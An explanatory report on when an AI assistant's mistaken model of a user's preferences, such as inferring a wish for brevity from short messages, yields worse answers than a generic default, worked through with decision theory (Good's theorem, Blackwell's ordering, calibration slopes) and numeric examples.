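# When a Wrong Model of a User's Preferences Does Worse than a Generic Default

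## What is a user model, and what default does it compete with?

A chatbot or other AI assistant personalizes its answers by keeping some record of a user and predicting from it what the user wants. This is meant to work better than treating everyone alike, but sometimes it works worse. For example, an assistant might infer from a user's short messages that the user likes short answers, and begin to give two sentences where it used to give a page. If the user is actually typing on a phone and wants the whole explanation, an assistant with no information about this user would have given a more useful answer.

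The mistake is easy to make, because people who write short messages may want different kinds of replies. *LikeBench* (2025), a benchmark for how likable a personalized assistant is, lists people who always want brevity, people who always want elaboration, people who want short replies in casual chat but depth on technical problems, and people who match the length of whoever they are talking to. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses about 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt. It estimates that only 9% of users prefer the shorter response when accuracy and other features are held fixed. Short messages would therefore have to be about ten times as common among users who prefer short responses as among other users before they made that preference more likely than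 not.

### What assistants keep about a user

A user model is whatever an assistant uses to predict what one particular user wants. The most readable form is a written profile. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) got ChatGPT to print its profile of him, a summary added to the model's context (the text it reads before answering) at the start of every new chat. He posted the full copy on GitHub as simonw (2025). One entry gives his average message length, the kind of data behind the opening mistake. Another lists an inferred preference for in-depth explanations of technical topics but concise answers to straightforward technical questions.

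Other assistants store separate memories ("is vegetarian") and retrieve the ones that seem relevant to a request. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 such entries from 80 ChatGPT users who donated their histories. Only 4% followed a detectable request to remember something. ChatGPT created the rest unasked, though 84% of all the entries were based directly on what the user had said. OpenAI has since moved further from note-taking. *Dreaming*, its June 2026 announcement, describes a background process that synthesizes memory from many conversations at once. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. The page also describes an "Unpersonalized" temporary chat that uses no memories or custom instructions.

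A user model can also be a short list of numbers. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like a response. Users share nearly all of its parameters, and each has only a small vector of personal weights on shared features. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) estimates a similar vector for a new user from a few of their choices between pairs of answers. Findings about one form of user model may not carry over to another. *Tailored to you* (2026), which studies profiles and summaries placed in the prompt, warns that fine-tuning on a user's data or training on a personal reward model could produce quite different behaviour.

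### The terms

In this report, θ is what the user wants, x is the data about the user, a is the answer, and u(a, θ) is how much a user with preferences θ benefits from the answer a.

The *population prior* is the distribution of preferences across users, before the assistant knows anything about this one:

$$p(\theta)$$

For answer length, Fradkin and colleagues estimate a bell curve with mean 0.39 and standard deviation 0.30, in units of log-odds of winning a vote.

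The *generic default* is the answer with the best average payoff under that prior:

$$a_0 = \arg\max_a \; E_{p(\theta)}[u(a,\theta)]$$

In the Arena study, the default is a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had the highest average utility of the ten candidates, so a platform that did not personalize would serve it to everyone.

The *likelihood* is the user model's account of how probable the user's behaviour is, given each possible set of preferences:

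$$q(x \mid \theta)$$

For a user who writes short messages, the likelihood of a preference for long answers is the probability that someone with that preference would write messages this short. Fradkin and colleagues model votes with the logistic formula, in which a user whose utilities for two responses are V_A and V_B picks A over B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)).

The *posterior* is the belief that results from combining the prior with the data by Bayes' rule:

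$$q(\theta \mid x) \propto q(x \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

*Conditioning on the user model* means choosing the answer that is best according to the posterior:

$$a(x) = \arg\max_a \; E_{q(\theta \mid x)}[u(a,\theta)]$$

Few deployed assistants compute any of this explicitly. But a language model that reads "prefers concise answers" in a profile and writes two sentences has still acted on a prediction, and we can ask whether the evidence justified it.

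### The answer-length example

Let d be one user's ideal answer length minus the average ideal, in standard deviations, so that d has mean 0 and variance 1 across users. If an answer's length is a on the same scale, this user's loss is (a − d)², and the payoff is minus that loss. Giving everyone the same a has an expected loss of a² + 1. The best such default is a = 0, the average ideal length, with an expected loss of 1, so a user model does better only if its expected loss is below 1.

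In the short-messages example, suppose the user's real ideal is d = +0.5, but the assistant concludes that it is d = −1.5, with a posterior variance of 0.2. Under the user model, answering at −1.5 has an expected loss of 0.2, while the default has an expected loss of 1.5² + 0.2 = 2.45, so the tailored answer appears much better. Its actual loss is (−1.5 − 0.5)² = 4, while the default's would have been 0.25.

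One bad miss proves little, since a sound user model will also miss now and then. What counts is the *true expected payoff*, the average under the real distribution P of users and their behaviour:

$$E_P[u(a(x),\theta)]$$

The *value of information* is the true expected payoff of conditioning on the user model minus that of using the default. When it is negative, the user model does worse than the default. An expected payoff computed from the user model cannot show which does better, because it reflects the model's errors.

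Evaluations can go wrong in the same way. If an assistant is scored on how closely it follows the profile, the two-sentence answer gets full marks. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) therefore score a response against what the user meant by the request, regardless of what the stored memories contain. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) use the generic answer as an explicit baseline, so personalization succeeds only if the response improves on it.

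### Three faults

A user model can have *too little data*. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1,396 people's ratings of 29,347 responses. People differed stably in how much weight they gave to length, but with a median of six conversations per person, the estimates of individual weights were poor. If the assistant correctly accounts for how little data it has, its posterior stays close to the prior and its answers stay close to the default. By a classical theorem, free information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who uses it correctly. Too little data therefore does harm on average only when combined with another fault, usually that the assistant treats the data as stronger evidence than they are.

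A user model is *misspecified* when no setting of its parameters matches how the data really arise. For example, if it stores preferred length as a single number, no value describes a person who wants quick replies in chat and long ones on a hard problem. The likelihood can also be wrong about what a user's behaviour shows. Zhang and colleagues had a language model extract lasting traits from real conversations, then sorted the reasons human annotators doubted some of them. In 53.9% of the doubtful cases the language model had overgeneralized, for example by concluding from one translation request that the user "is learning French". In another 16.1% it had mistaken the content of a task for information about the user, for example by concluding from a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) calls claims that go beyond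 the evidence "over-inference" and introduces a benchmark to measure it. There was also little data in the French case, but a sound likelihood would have let one translation request move the posterior only slightly.

The remaining fault is a correct prediction of the wrong target. Feng and colleagues give the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to fall asleep to. The stored preference is true, but fast tracks are still a bad answer. Chen and colleagues found that the importance people gave to qualities such as factuality or creativity in a survey did not predict how much they rewarded length when they rated actual answers, though designers tend to treat the two as the same target. A user model could reproduce the survey perfectly and still get the length wrong. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while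 interacting with a system. If so, an accurate forecast of what a user will want may be a forecast of the assistant's own influence.

The boundaries are not sharp. The music case could also be called misspecification, since a user model with a term for the occasion would have handled it. The distinction still matters in practice, because testing accuracy on the user's past behaviour can reveal a bad likelihood but will not reveal a wrong target.

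### Whom the default fails

The default is still not neutral. Its expected loss of 1 is an average, and individual losses can differ widely. A user at d = 0 loses nothing, while a user at d = 2 loses 4. If d follows a bell curve, the roughly one-third of users who lie more than one standard deviation from the mean account for about four-fifths of the total loss. If users instead form two equal groups at −1 and +1, no user's preferences match the default, and everyone loses exactly 1.

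*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes the "average user" as a person who may not exist. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the default tends to match the majority's preference. In Gârbacea's illustration, 60% of annotators want directness and 40% want caveats, and the trained model gives all of them direct answers. The Arena estimates show a real split over tables. A user with average tastes slightly favours a response with a table, but 42% of users prefer one without. When Fradkin and colleagues simulated users from those estimates and gave each one a single model for every prompt, the default was not the best model for 53% of them.

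The default is also somebody's choice. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) accuses AI labs of "private, unaccountable sovereignty" because they define truth and appropriate behaviour for a global audience.

### The case for each side

Gârbacea's argument for personalizing starts with those underserved users. Gârbacea argues that an assistant that adapts its detail, formality and technical depth would help people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. It would stop imposing the norms of the English-speaking, Western and educated annotators who dominate the training data, and it would spare users from repeating their instructions. OpenAI's case is more practical. In one of its demonstrations, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash control underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT returns a checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With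 memory, it names a trigger that fits the user's camera housing. The example is persuasive, but it relies on a camera model the user has mentioned, and an assistant usually has to guess whether someone prefers short answers.

Willison favours the default because he wants to control what goes into the model. When he asked ChatGPT to dress a dog in a pelican costume, it added a sign reading "Half Moon Bay" because earlier chats had mentioned the town. He also had to rerun a test of whether a model could locate a photograph, because his chat history had already revealed the area. His objection is to uncontrolled memory, and he asked for memory confined to a single project, which OpenAI later released. A shared default also helps public oversight, since auditors and regulators have no common behaviour to examine if every user's assistant behaves differently. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*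 (2026) adds that personalizing to each user risks narrowing what people read and reinforcing what they already think, and notes calls to limit personalization.

Gârbacea responds to that public argument and five other objections. Some critics say current assistants are good enough, and Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have nothing to compare them with and that satisfaction figures hide the minority. Gârbacea argues that small per-user add-ons to a shared model and learning from a few examples make the cost and data problems tractable. Others would improve raw capability first, but Gârbacea answers that for many uses performance means fitting the user. For shared standards, Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which style, tone and length adapt freely, value-laden topics need safeguards, and factual accuracy and safety stay the same for everyone. This works well for answer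 length, which auditors don't need to hold constant. The reply on manipulation is weaker. Gârbacea says that forcing majority preferences on everyone is also manipulation, which may be true, but this doesn't show that the two are equally dangerous.

The last objection is that preferences are too unstable to learn from, and Gârbacea's answer is to model them better. That assumes the model improves before the assistant acts on it. The promise that nobody ends up worse off depends on the same assumption, because a user at d = 0 already gets the ideal length from the default and loses from any change. Gârbacea does recommend that a system ask when it is unsure whether someone wants detail or brevity. But this safeguard works only if the posterior reflects the doubt, and an assistant that places the user at d = −1.5 with a variance of 0.2 has little reason to ask.

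## Why can information about a user make an assistant's choices worse?

Information about a user can make an assistant's choices worse if the assistant misreads it, as an assistant with a misspecified user model may. If the assistant reads the information correctly, it should do no worse on average, because it can always disregard what it learns and give the default answer. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. The proof is a good theoretical reason to let an assistant see any free data about its user, provided that the assistant reads the data correctly.

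### Good's theorem

Others found the result before Good did. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces it to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey also had it in his unpublished notes.

Suppose an assistant can see data x about a user, at no cost, before it chooses an answer. Suppose also that its prior and its likelihood are the true ones, so that its posterior equals the true distribution of preferences among users with those data, P(θ | x). The theorem is that conditioning on the data has a true expected payoff at least as high as the default's:

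$$E_P[u(a(x),\theta)] \;\ge\; E_P[u(a_0,\theta)]$$

To prove it, take any particular x. The answer a(x) is by definition the one with the highest expected payoff given x, so for those users it does at least as well as the default:

$$E_P[u(a(x),\theta)\mid x] \;\ge\; E_P[u(a_0,\theta)\mid x]$$

We now average both sides over x, weighting each x by its true probability. The left side becomes the true expected payoff of using the data, and the right side becomes that of the default, because a₀ is the same answer whatever x is. Using the data therefore does at least as well as the default on average. The gain is strictly positive if there is any chance of data that would make some other answer better than a₀.

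The theorem is about averages, so true information can still mislead in a single case. In one of Pettigrew's examples, sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out averages 7, so you stay in. If you learn that it won't rain, the average for going out rises to 10, so you go out. If it then turns out to be windy, you get 6 instead of the 8 you would have had indoors. But over all three kinds of weather, knowing whether it will rain raises your average from 8 to 9.33.

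With a misspecified user model, the step that fails is the inequality for a particular x. The assistant picks the answer that is best under its own posterior q(θ | x), but the inequality compares payoffs under P(θ | x). The probabilities used to choose must be those used to score the choice. When they differ, the proof still goes through with q on both sides, but then it shows only that the assistant *expects* to gain. (Exact agreement is more than the theorem needs: it is enough to have Total Trust, the condition under which one would let another's probabilities decide any choice rather than take a fixed option.)

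### Brief or detailed?

Suppose 40% of users want brief answers and 60% want detailed ones. An answer scores 1 if it matches what the user wants and 0 if it doesn't. The default is to give everyone a detailed answer, which scores 0.60 on average.

The assistant can also see whether a user writes short messages. According to its user model, 90% of the users who want brief answers write short messages, and so do 20% of those who want detail. The 90% is right. But the 20% should be 70%, perhaps because many people who want a full explanation are typing on a phone. For every 100 users, the numbers are:

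| | Want brief | Want detailed | Share wanting brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short messages, by the user model | 36 | 12 | 75% |
| Short messages, in reality | 36 | 42 | 46% |
| Long messages, by the user model | 4 | 48 | 8% |
| Long messages, in reality | 4 | 18 | 18% |

The assistant therefore gives brief answers to people who write short messages and detailed answers to the rest. It expects to satisfy 36 + 48 = 84 users in 100, for a payoff of 0.84, but it actually satisfies 36 + 18 = 54. An assistant with the correct likelihood would infer that most people who write short messages want detail, so it would keep the default for everyone and earn 0.60. Message length doesn't improve that assistant's payoff, and using it leads the misspecified assistant to satisfy 6 fewer users in 100 than the default would.

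The misspecified assistant could have ignored the messages, but it calculated that doing so would lose 24 users in 100. It could have noticed that its model was wrong, since the model predicts short messages from 48 users in 100 and 78 actually write them. But that count alone doesn't show which assumption was wrong. The same count would be expected if the assumed likelihood were correct and 83% of people wanted brief answers.

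This can happen even when the data are true. Pettigrew imagines a ball that is equally likely to be red, yellow or blue. If it is red or yellow, you hear "red or yellow", and if it is blue, you hear "yellow or blue". A bet on yellow costs £4 and pays £10. If you take either statement at face value, you give yellow a probability of one half, so you always bet and lose £0.67 on average. Someone who knows how the statements are chosen knows that "yellow or blue" means the ball is blue, so they bet only after hearing "red or yellow" and gain £0.67 on average. Similarly, the short messages are genuine, but the assistant is wrong about who tends to send them.

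Morris and Shin (1997), in *The rationality and efficacy of decisions under uncertainty*, proved that information can have negative value for people in the assistant's position, who know the prior but not how the signals really arise. Braghieri (2023), in *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication*, extended the analysis to people who also have the wrong prior or don't follow Bayes' rule. Braghieri's example is a driver in Germany who wrongly believes they can read German and enters a car park through the gate marked "Ausfahrt", which means exit.

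Braghieri shows that, with two possible preferences and two possible signals, information is at least as good as none in every decision if and only if the belief after each signal lies between the true prior and the true posterior. For example, a short message should raise the probability that a user wants brevity from 40% to 46%, but the user model raises it to 75%, which is outside that range and can make some decisions worse. A belief of 43% would also be inaccurate, but it would do no harm because it is within the range.

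Braghieri also shows that misread information can be worth more than the theorem would suggest if it makes up for a bad prior. Suppose the assistant wrongly thought that 60% of users wanted brief answers. It would then default to brief answers, which satisfy only 40 users in 100, and using the messages, even misread, would raise that to 54. So using the messages does worse than the default in the example only because the default was right about the population.

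Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's argument does not apply when you are deciding whether *someone else* should learn something before they choose. A designer deciding whether to show the assistant a user's messages is in this position and can sensibly withhold them, but a small doubt about the user model isn't enough reason to do so. Suppose the designer thinks that either the user model's figures or the true ones in the table could be correct. Showing the messages would gain 0.24 if the user model is right and lose 0.06 if it is wrong, so it is worth doing if the user model has more than a 20% chance of being right.

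### Blackwell's ordering

Good's theorem compares having some data with having none. In papers from 1951 and 1953, the statistician David Blackwell compared one source of data with another. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes one source as more informative than another if every decision maker weakly prefers it, whatever their decision problem. Blackwell proved that this is true exactly when adding noise to the more informative source can reproduce the less informative one. Statisticians call the noisier version a *garbling*. The process that produces it can use the original data but no other information about what the user wants.

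For example, a profile that a program writes from a user's chat history is a garbling of that history. An assistant with a correct likelihood and unlimited capacity to read would never do better with the profile than with the history. Good's theorem is the special case in which the garbling removes all the information. Many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way. A record of message lengths and a record of topics each contain information the other lacks, so which one is better depends on the decision.

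An assistant that misreads information can do better with a less informative source. Suppose that half of the messages in the example, picked at random, never reach the assistant, and it gives those users the default. This is a garbling, so it could never help an assistant with a correct model. But the misspecified assistant's payoff rises from 0.54 to 0.57. In *The benefits of being misinformed*, Roel and Staab (2021) work out when wrong beliefs and misperceived information change the ranking of two sources, and when they reverse it.

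### The cost of the rule's errors

Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, offer a way to keep track of what goes wrong. They consider an experimenter who collects data that somebody else will act on, by a rule the experimenter can't change. The rule can be anything that turns data into an action, including a significance test, a frozen neural network or a misspecified user model. Writing ℓ(a, θ) for the loss from answer a, they split the rule's total expected loss into two parts:

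$$\underbrace{E_P[\ell(a(x),\theta)]}_{\text{total loss}} \;=\; \underbrace{E_P\Big[\min_a E_P[\ell(a,\theta)\mid x]\Big]}_{\text{unavoidable loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{C}_{\text{cost of the rule's errors}}$$

The unavoidable loss is what remains even if someone reads the data perfectly and always gives the best answer. C, which Iqbal and Rainforth call the incompatibility cost, is the average extra loss from giving the rule's answer instead of that best one, and it is never negative.

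In the brief-or-detailed example, the loss is 1 minus the payoff. The unavoidable loss is 0.40, since even an assistant that interprets these messages perfectly satisfies only 60 users in 100. Errors add 0.06, all from users who write short messages and would have been better served by the default, for a total loss of 0.46.

We can use the same split to compare a user model with the default. Good data reduce the unavoidable loss to below the default's loss, and this reduction is the gain a perfect reader would get from the data. The user model does better than the default if that gain exceeds C, and worse if it is less than C. Here even a perfect reader would gain nothing from the data, so any error makes the user model worse than the default.

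When the loss is a squared distance, as it was for answer length, C is the average squared distance between the answer given and the true posterior mean. Suppose people who write short messages really have ideals averaging −0.2, slightly below the population's. An answer at −1.5 then adds 1.3² = 1.69 to the unavoidable loss for these users, while the default, at 0, adds 0.2² = 0.04.

### When more data never hurt

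A more informative source can only lower the unavoidable loss, but it may raise the loss from errors by a larger amount. Iqbal and Rainforth give the exact condition under which the total loss never rises.

Let b be the *correct* posterior, and suppose that the rule's answer depends only on b. The rule may be a bad one, but it gives the same answer to any two sets of data that should lead to the same belief. Let r(b) be the expected loss from that answer when b is the true distribution of the user's preferences. Then, with finitely many possible preferences, more informative data never raise the rule's total loss if and only if r is concave:

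$$r(\lambda b_1 + (1-\lambda) b_2) \;\ge\; \lambda\, r(b_1) + (1-\lambda)\, r(b_2)$$

Here b₁ and b₂ are any two beliefs and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. This is the right condition because a less informative source lumps together users whom a better source would separate, and the correct belief about the lumped group is the weighted average of the beliefs about its parts. Concavity means that separating the users never increases the expected loss. If concavity fails for some b₁ and b₂, we can construct a source that separates users into those two groups, and the rule will do worse with it than with a source that lumps them together.

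Always giving the best answer satisfies the condition. In the brief-or-detailed example, if b is the probability that a user wants brevity, the expected loss from the best answer is the smaller of b and 1 − b. The graph of this loss is concave, shaped like a tent with its peak at b = 0.5.

If an assistant switches to brief answers too early, at b = 0.45, its expected loss rises to 0.45, jumps to 0.55 at the switch, and then falls, so it is no longer concave. With no data, b is 0.40 and so is the loss. The messages divide users into two groups. In the first, 78% of users have b = 0.46 and get brief answers, with an expected loss of 0.54. The other 22% have b = 0.18 and get detailed answers, with an expected loss of 0.18. The average loss is 0.46, the same total as in the earlier calculation.

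The concavity test doesn't apply when an assistant responds differently to two pieces of evidence that should lead to the same belief. This can happen with user models, because an assistant might badly misread message length and still correctly interpret "please keep it short". The loss can still be split into an unavoidable part and a part caused by errors, because that split holds for any rule.

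### Which ways of updating keep the guarantee?

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, finds very few imperfect ways of updating under which more data never hurt. Whitmeyer mostly considers agents who distort the correct posterior in the same way whatever the source of the data, and scores their choices by the correct probabilities. Within this class, Bayes' rule is the only way of updating for which more information never hurts any decision and always helps at least one.

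If we drop the requirement that more information sometimes helps, the only safe rule in this class besides a perfect reading is to hold the same belief regardless of the data. This is true when there are three or more possible preferences and the distortion is continuous. An assistant that always gives the generic default holds a fixed belief of this kind, the population prior.

With just two possible preferences, another safe option is what Whitmeyer calls extreme-belief aversion. The agent follows the correct posterior but keeps its belief between a lower and an upper limit. For example, it might never become more than 80% sure that a user wants brevity. Past a limit, the agent sticks with the choice that was best at that limit, so it may miss some improvements but never switches to something worse.

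Caution in general doesn't have this property. Whitmeyer, like Braghieri, distinguishes overreaction, where the belief moves further from the prior than it should, from underreaction, where it moves only part of the way. An agent that overreacts will do worse with the information than without it in at least one possible decision, and the loss can be arbitrarily large. An agent that underreacts never does worse with some information than with none, but it can do worse with more information than with less.

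Whitmeyer's example of this is a choice between a safe option that pays 0 and a gamble that pays 20 if it succeeds and −30 if it fails. The gamble is worth taking if its chance of success is above 60%. The agent starts out believing the chance is 50%, and it always updates its belief half as far as it should. Suppose a source shows either that failure is certain or that the chance of success is 75%. When the source shows 75%, the agent believes the chance is 62.5% and gambles, so its average payoff over both results is 5. Now suppose a finer source splits the 75% cases into equal groups at 62.5% and 87.5%. The agent should gamble in both groups, but in the 62.5% group it believes the chance is only about 56% and declines, which lowers its average payoff to about 4.6.

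The agent wouldn't notice the drop. If we score its choices by its own beliefs instead of the correct ones, the finer source looks better, with an expected payoff of about 1.5 instead of 0.8. Whitmeyer proves that, under this more generous scoring, every distortion that rescales and shifts the correct posterior by fixed amounts, including moving halfway, passes the strict test. So an assistant can expect every additional piece of user data to improve its choices while its users get worse answers.

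The result rules out several popular models of how people update, including confirmation bias and David Grether's model, which gives fixed weights to the prior and the evidence. Whitmeyer constructs an exception in which the distortion limits extreme beliefs, with limits that relax as the source becomes more informative. But such an agent has to interpret the same observation differently depending on what else it might have observed, which would be odd to build into an assistant.

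### Choosing what to find out

An assistant or its designer can often choose what to find out about a user. A standard method is to pick the source with the highest *expected information gain*, the average reduction in uncertainty that the model predicts. Callahan and Catanach (2026), in *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment*, show that when the model or the inference is wrong, the sources ranked as most informative can do harm by amplifying the model's bias and leading to confident but incorrect conclusions.

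One reason is that the calculation of how informative a source will be uses the likelihood twice. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) explains that the likelihood determines both the conclusion drawn from each result and how often that result is expected. The same error in the likelihood can therefore make a source look informative and lead to wrong conclusions from it.

For example, suppose the assistant can use either message length or a "keep it brief" checkbox, but not both. The user model correctly assumes that 60% of users who want brief answers tick the checkbox, and 10% of those who want detail. It predicts a payoff of 0.84 and an information gain of 0.38 bits from message length, compared with 0.78 and 0.21 bits from the checkbox. By either measure, the assistant chooses message length. Its actual payoff is 0.54, while the checkbox would have given 0.78. Message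 length actually provides only 0.04 bits of information about what users want. Because the assistant misreads it, its beliefs end up 0.19 bits worse than the population prior, measured by the average logarithm of the probability assigned to the truth.

A better measure would count that loss. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes the Expected Generalized Information Gain, which measures the information gained or lost against a true model when the experimenter plans with a flawed one. Callahan and Catanach show that this measure violates the usual axioms for the value of an experiment, and that Blackwell's guarantee also fails once the model is wrong. They conclude that the axioms should change, and propose new ones that the measure satisfies.

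In practice, nobody has the true model to score against. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* instead plans for the worst case among models within a set distance of the assumed one. Some limit is necessary because, if any model were possible, the data might be unrelated to what the user wants, and no source would be worth consulting.

Iqbal and Rainforth measured how much worse outcomes can be when data are collected without considering who will use them. In their simulation, a manufacturer inspects a batch of goods, divided into 16 zones, before a sceptical consumer decides whether to accept it. The consumer suspects four of the zones and wants to be at least 80% sure that the batch is good. When the manufacturer planned inspections as if it were making the decision itself, it usually stopped early, and the consumer accepted fewer than 1% of batches. The average loss was 0.648,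 compared with 0.524 for inspecting zones at random. Planning around the consumer's rule reduced the loss to 0.265. More data did help, since forcing the first plan to use its whole inspection budget cut its loss to 0.414. But the result is a good reason to test sources of user data with the assistant that will use them.

Adding a source that the assistant reads correctly may not fix the problem either. Kornemann (2026), in *Robustly Non-Harmful Information for Biased Learners*, gives the example of an investor with two assets, A and B, that both return 1. One report gives the return on A, and another gives the average return on A and B. The investor wrongly thinks that both reports overstate A's return by 25%, and so infers 0.8 for A and, correctly, 1 for B. The investor then gets a third report, on the sum of the returns, and understands it perfectly and trusts it completely. The two estimates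 must now add up to 2 instead of 1.8. The adjustment that conflicts least with the misread reports raises B to about 1.21 and lowers A to about 0.79, which moves both estimates further from the truth.

Kornemann proves that when there are several unknowns, any additional source can make the result worse if the other sources are misread in certain ways, even by an arbitrarily small amount. This can't happen with only one unknown. A user's preferences have many dimensions, so an assistant that learns a user's preferred length from a reliable source could in principle get worse at judging their preferred tone. Whether a long stream of data would eventually correct such errors is a separate question.

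### Other reasons to refuse free information

Some decision theories allow or require people to refuse free information even when nobody misreads it. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not carry over to people with imprecise probabilities, who assign an event a range of probabilities instead of a single number. They prefer theories that merely permit such people to avoid free evidence over theories that require it. Neth notes that risk-sensitive rules, which depart from maximizing expected payoff, can also require people to refuse it, and argues that even people who maximize expected payoff should sometimes do so if they aren't certain they will update correctly. In all these cases, people refuse information because of how they evaluate the choice. The assistant in the brief-or-detailed example has precise probabilities, maximizes expected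 payoff and has no doubts about its updating, so it accepts the messages. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds that people who judge each policy by its worst case are safe as long as they can choose a policy that ignores the signal. The assistant could also have chosen such a policy, but its wrong likelihood led it to choose another.

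## How wrong can the user model be before the default does better?

For answer length, a user model can overestimate how much users differ from the average by up to a factor of two and still do better than giving everyone the same default length. The factor of two comes from measuring loss as a squared distance. For some other decisions, a much smaller error makes the model do worse than the default.

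### The slope test

Let m be the user model's prediction of d, so that the assistant answers at m. A prediction of m = 1 means that the user supposedly wants answers one standard deviation longer than average. Since d² averages 1 across users, the expected loss is

$$E[(m-d)^2] = 1 - 2E[dm] + E[m^2]$$

The default's expected loss is 1. The user model therefore does worse than the default exactly when E[m²] is greater than 2E[dm], or

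$$\beta = \frac{E[dm]}{E[m^2]} < \frac{1}{2}$$

β is the *calibration slope*: how far users really differ from the average, per unit of difference that the user model predicts. To see why one half is the limit, take all the users whom the model places at m = 1. If their real ideals average 0.7, an answer at 1 misses that average by 0.3 and the default misses it by 0.7, so the tailored answer is better. If their ideals average 0.3, the default is better. The two tie at 0.5, halfway between the default and the prediction. The spread of ideals within the group adds the same amount to both losses, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

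Large predictions count for more in the slope for all users. One user placed at 2 has as much weight as four users placed at 1, so a few large, wrong predictions can make a user model do worse than the default even if its predictions for everyone else are reasonable.

A user model's predictions can correlate with users' real preferences even if acting on them doesn't beat the default, so the correlation can't replace the slope. Multiplying every prediction by ten leaves the correlation unchanged, but it cuts the slope to a tenth of its value and makes the answers absurd.

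The assistant can also go only part of the way from the default to the prediction. If it answers at wm, where w is the weight on the prediction, its expected loss is

$$1 - E[m^2]\,(2\beta w - w^2)$$

The best weight is w = β, which reduces expected loss by β²E[m²] compared with the default. If β is positive, any weight between 0 and 2β also does better than the default. Full weight, w = 1, does better only if β is above one half, which is the same condition as the slope test. If β is negative, users tend to differ from the average in the direction opposite to the prediction, and every positive weight does worse than the default.

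So a user model that fails the slope test may still contain useful information. If its slope is positive, some smaller weight would make it better than the default. One way to reduce the weight is tempering, which makes the data move the posterior less. Setting the weight too low is safer than setting it too high, because any positive weight below the best one still improves on the default, while a weight more than twice the best one does worse.

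### One signal, read too confidently

Suppose the assistant sees a single signal x, equal to d plus random noise. It assumes the noise variance is 0.25, but the real variance is 2. If d and the noise both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of d equal to x times 1/(1 + noise variance). The assistant therefore multiplies x by 0.8, when it should multiply by one third.

For a multiplier k, the real expected loss is (1 − k)² + 2k². The first term comes from moving too little towards users who really are unusual, and the second from moving in response to noise.

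| Noise variance the assistant assumes | Multiplier | Real expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the signal (the default) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| 0 (takes the signal at face value) | 1 | 2.00 |

The assistant expects a loss of 0.20 and actually has a loss of 1.32. Its calibration slope is 0.42, just under the limit.

The user from the opening example fits these numbers. From a signal of −1.875, the assistant estimates that d = −1.5, with a posterior variance of 0.2. The user's real ideal is +0.5, so the noise was −2.375. Under the noise level the assistant assumes, that error is almost five standard deviations and should practically never happen. Under the actual noise level, it is 1.7 standard deviations, and errors at least that large in either direction affect about 9% of users.

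How far the assistant can underestimate the noise depends on how much noise there is. The user model does worse than the default when its multiplier is more than twice the right one. If the real noise variance is s², this happens when the assistant assumes a variance below

$$\frac{s^2 - 1}{2}$$

When s² is 1 or less, underestimating the variance never makes the assistant do worse than the default, because even taking the signal at face value does at least as well. When s² is 2, the limit is 0.5, so the assistant can assume as little as a quarter of the real variance before it does worse than the default. When s² is 9, the limit is 4, so assuming slightly less than half the real variance is enough to make it do worse. The assistant therefore needs a more accurate estimate of the variance when the signal is weak. This is a problem for personalization, because hints like message length are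 probably weak signals.

Counting the users who end up worse off is a poor substitute for these averages. About 54% of users get an answer further from their ideal than the default when the multiplier is 0.8, and 39% still do when it is correct. In the correct case, those 39% lose less in total than the other users gain, so the correct user model is well worth using.

### Estimates used as they are

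Some assistants may skip the prior altogether and act on a raw estimate. Suppose the estimate is d plus a bias b, the same for every user, plus noise with variance s². The loss is then simply b² + s², so the default does better when

$$b^2 + s^2 > \text{variance among users}$$

On our scale the variance among users is 1. A bias of 0.6 adds 0.36 to the loss and a noise variance of 0.7 adds 0.7. The total of 1.06 exceeds 1, so the default does better, although neither error alone would have been enough to make it so.

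Whether an estimate is accurate enough to use depends on how much users differ. Suppose an estimate of a user's ideal answer length is typically off by 60 words. Using it improves on the generic default if users' ideal lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words, but does worse than the default if the standard deviation is 40 words. How much real users differ has to be measured, and it may vary from one trait to another.

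### Yes-or-no departures

Often the assistant can't go part of the way. It either leaves out the explanation of a technical term or keeps it in, and either recommends the vegetarian restaurant or doesn't. Call it a *departure* when the user model makes the assistant do something other than the default. Let G be the gain from a departure that suits the user, L the loss from one that doesn't, and p the share of departures that suit. Departures pay on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, that is, when

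$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

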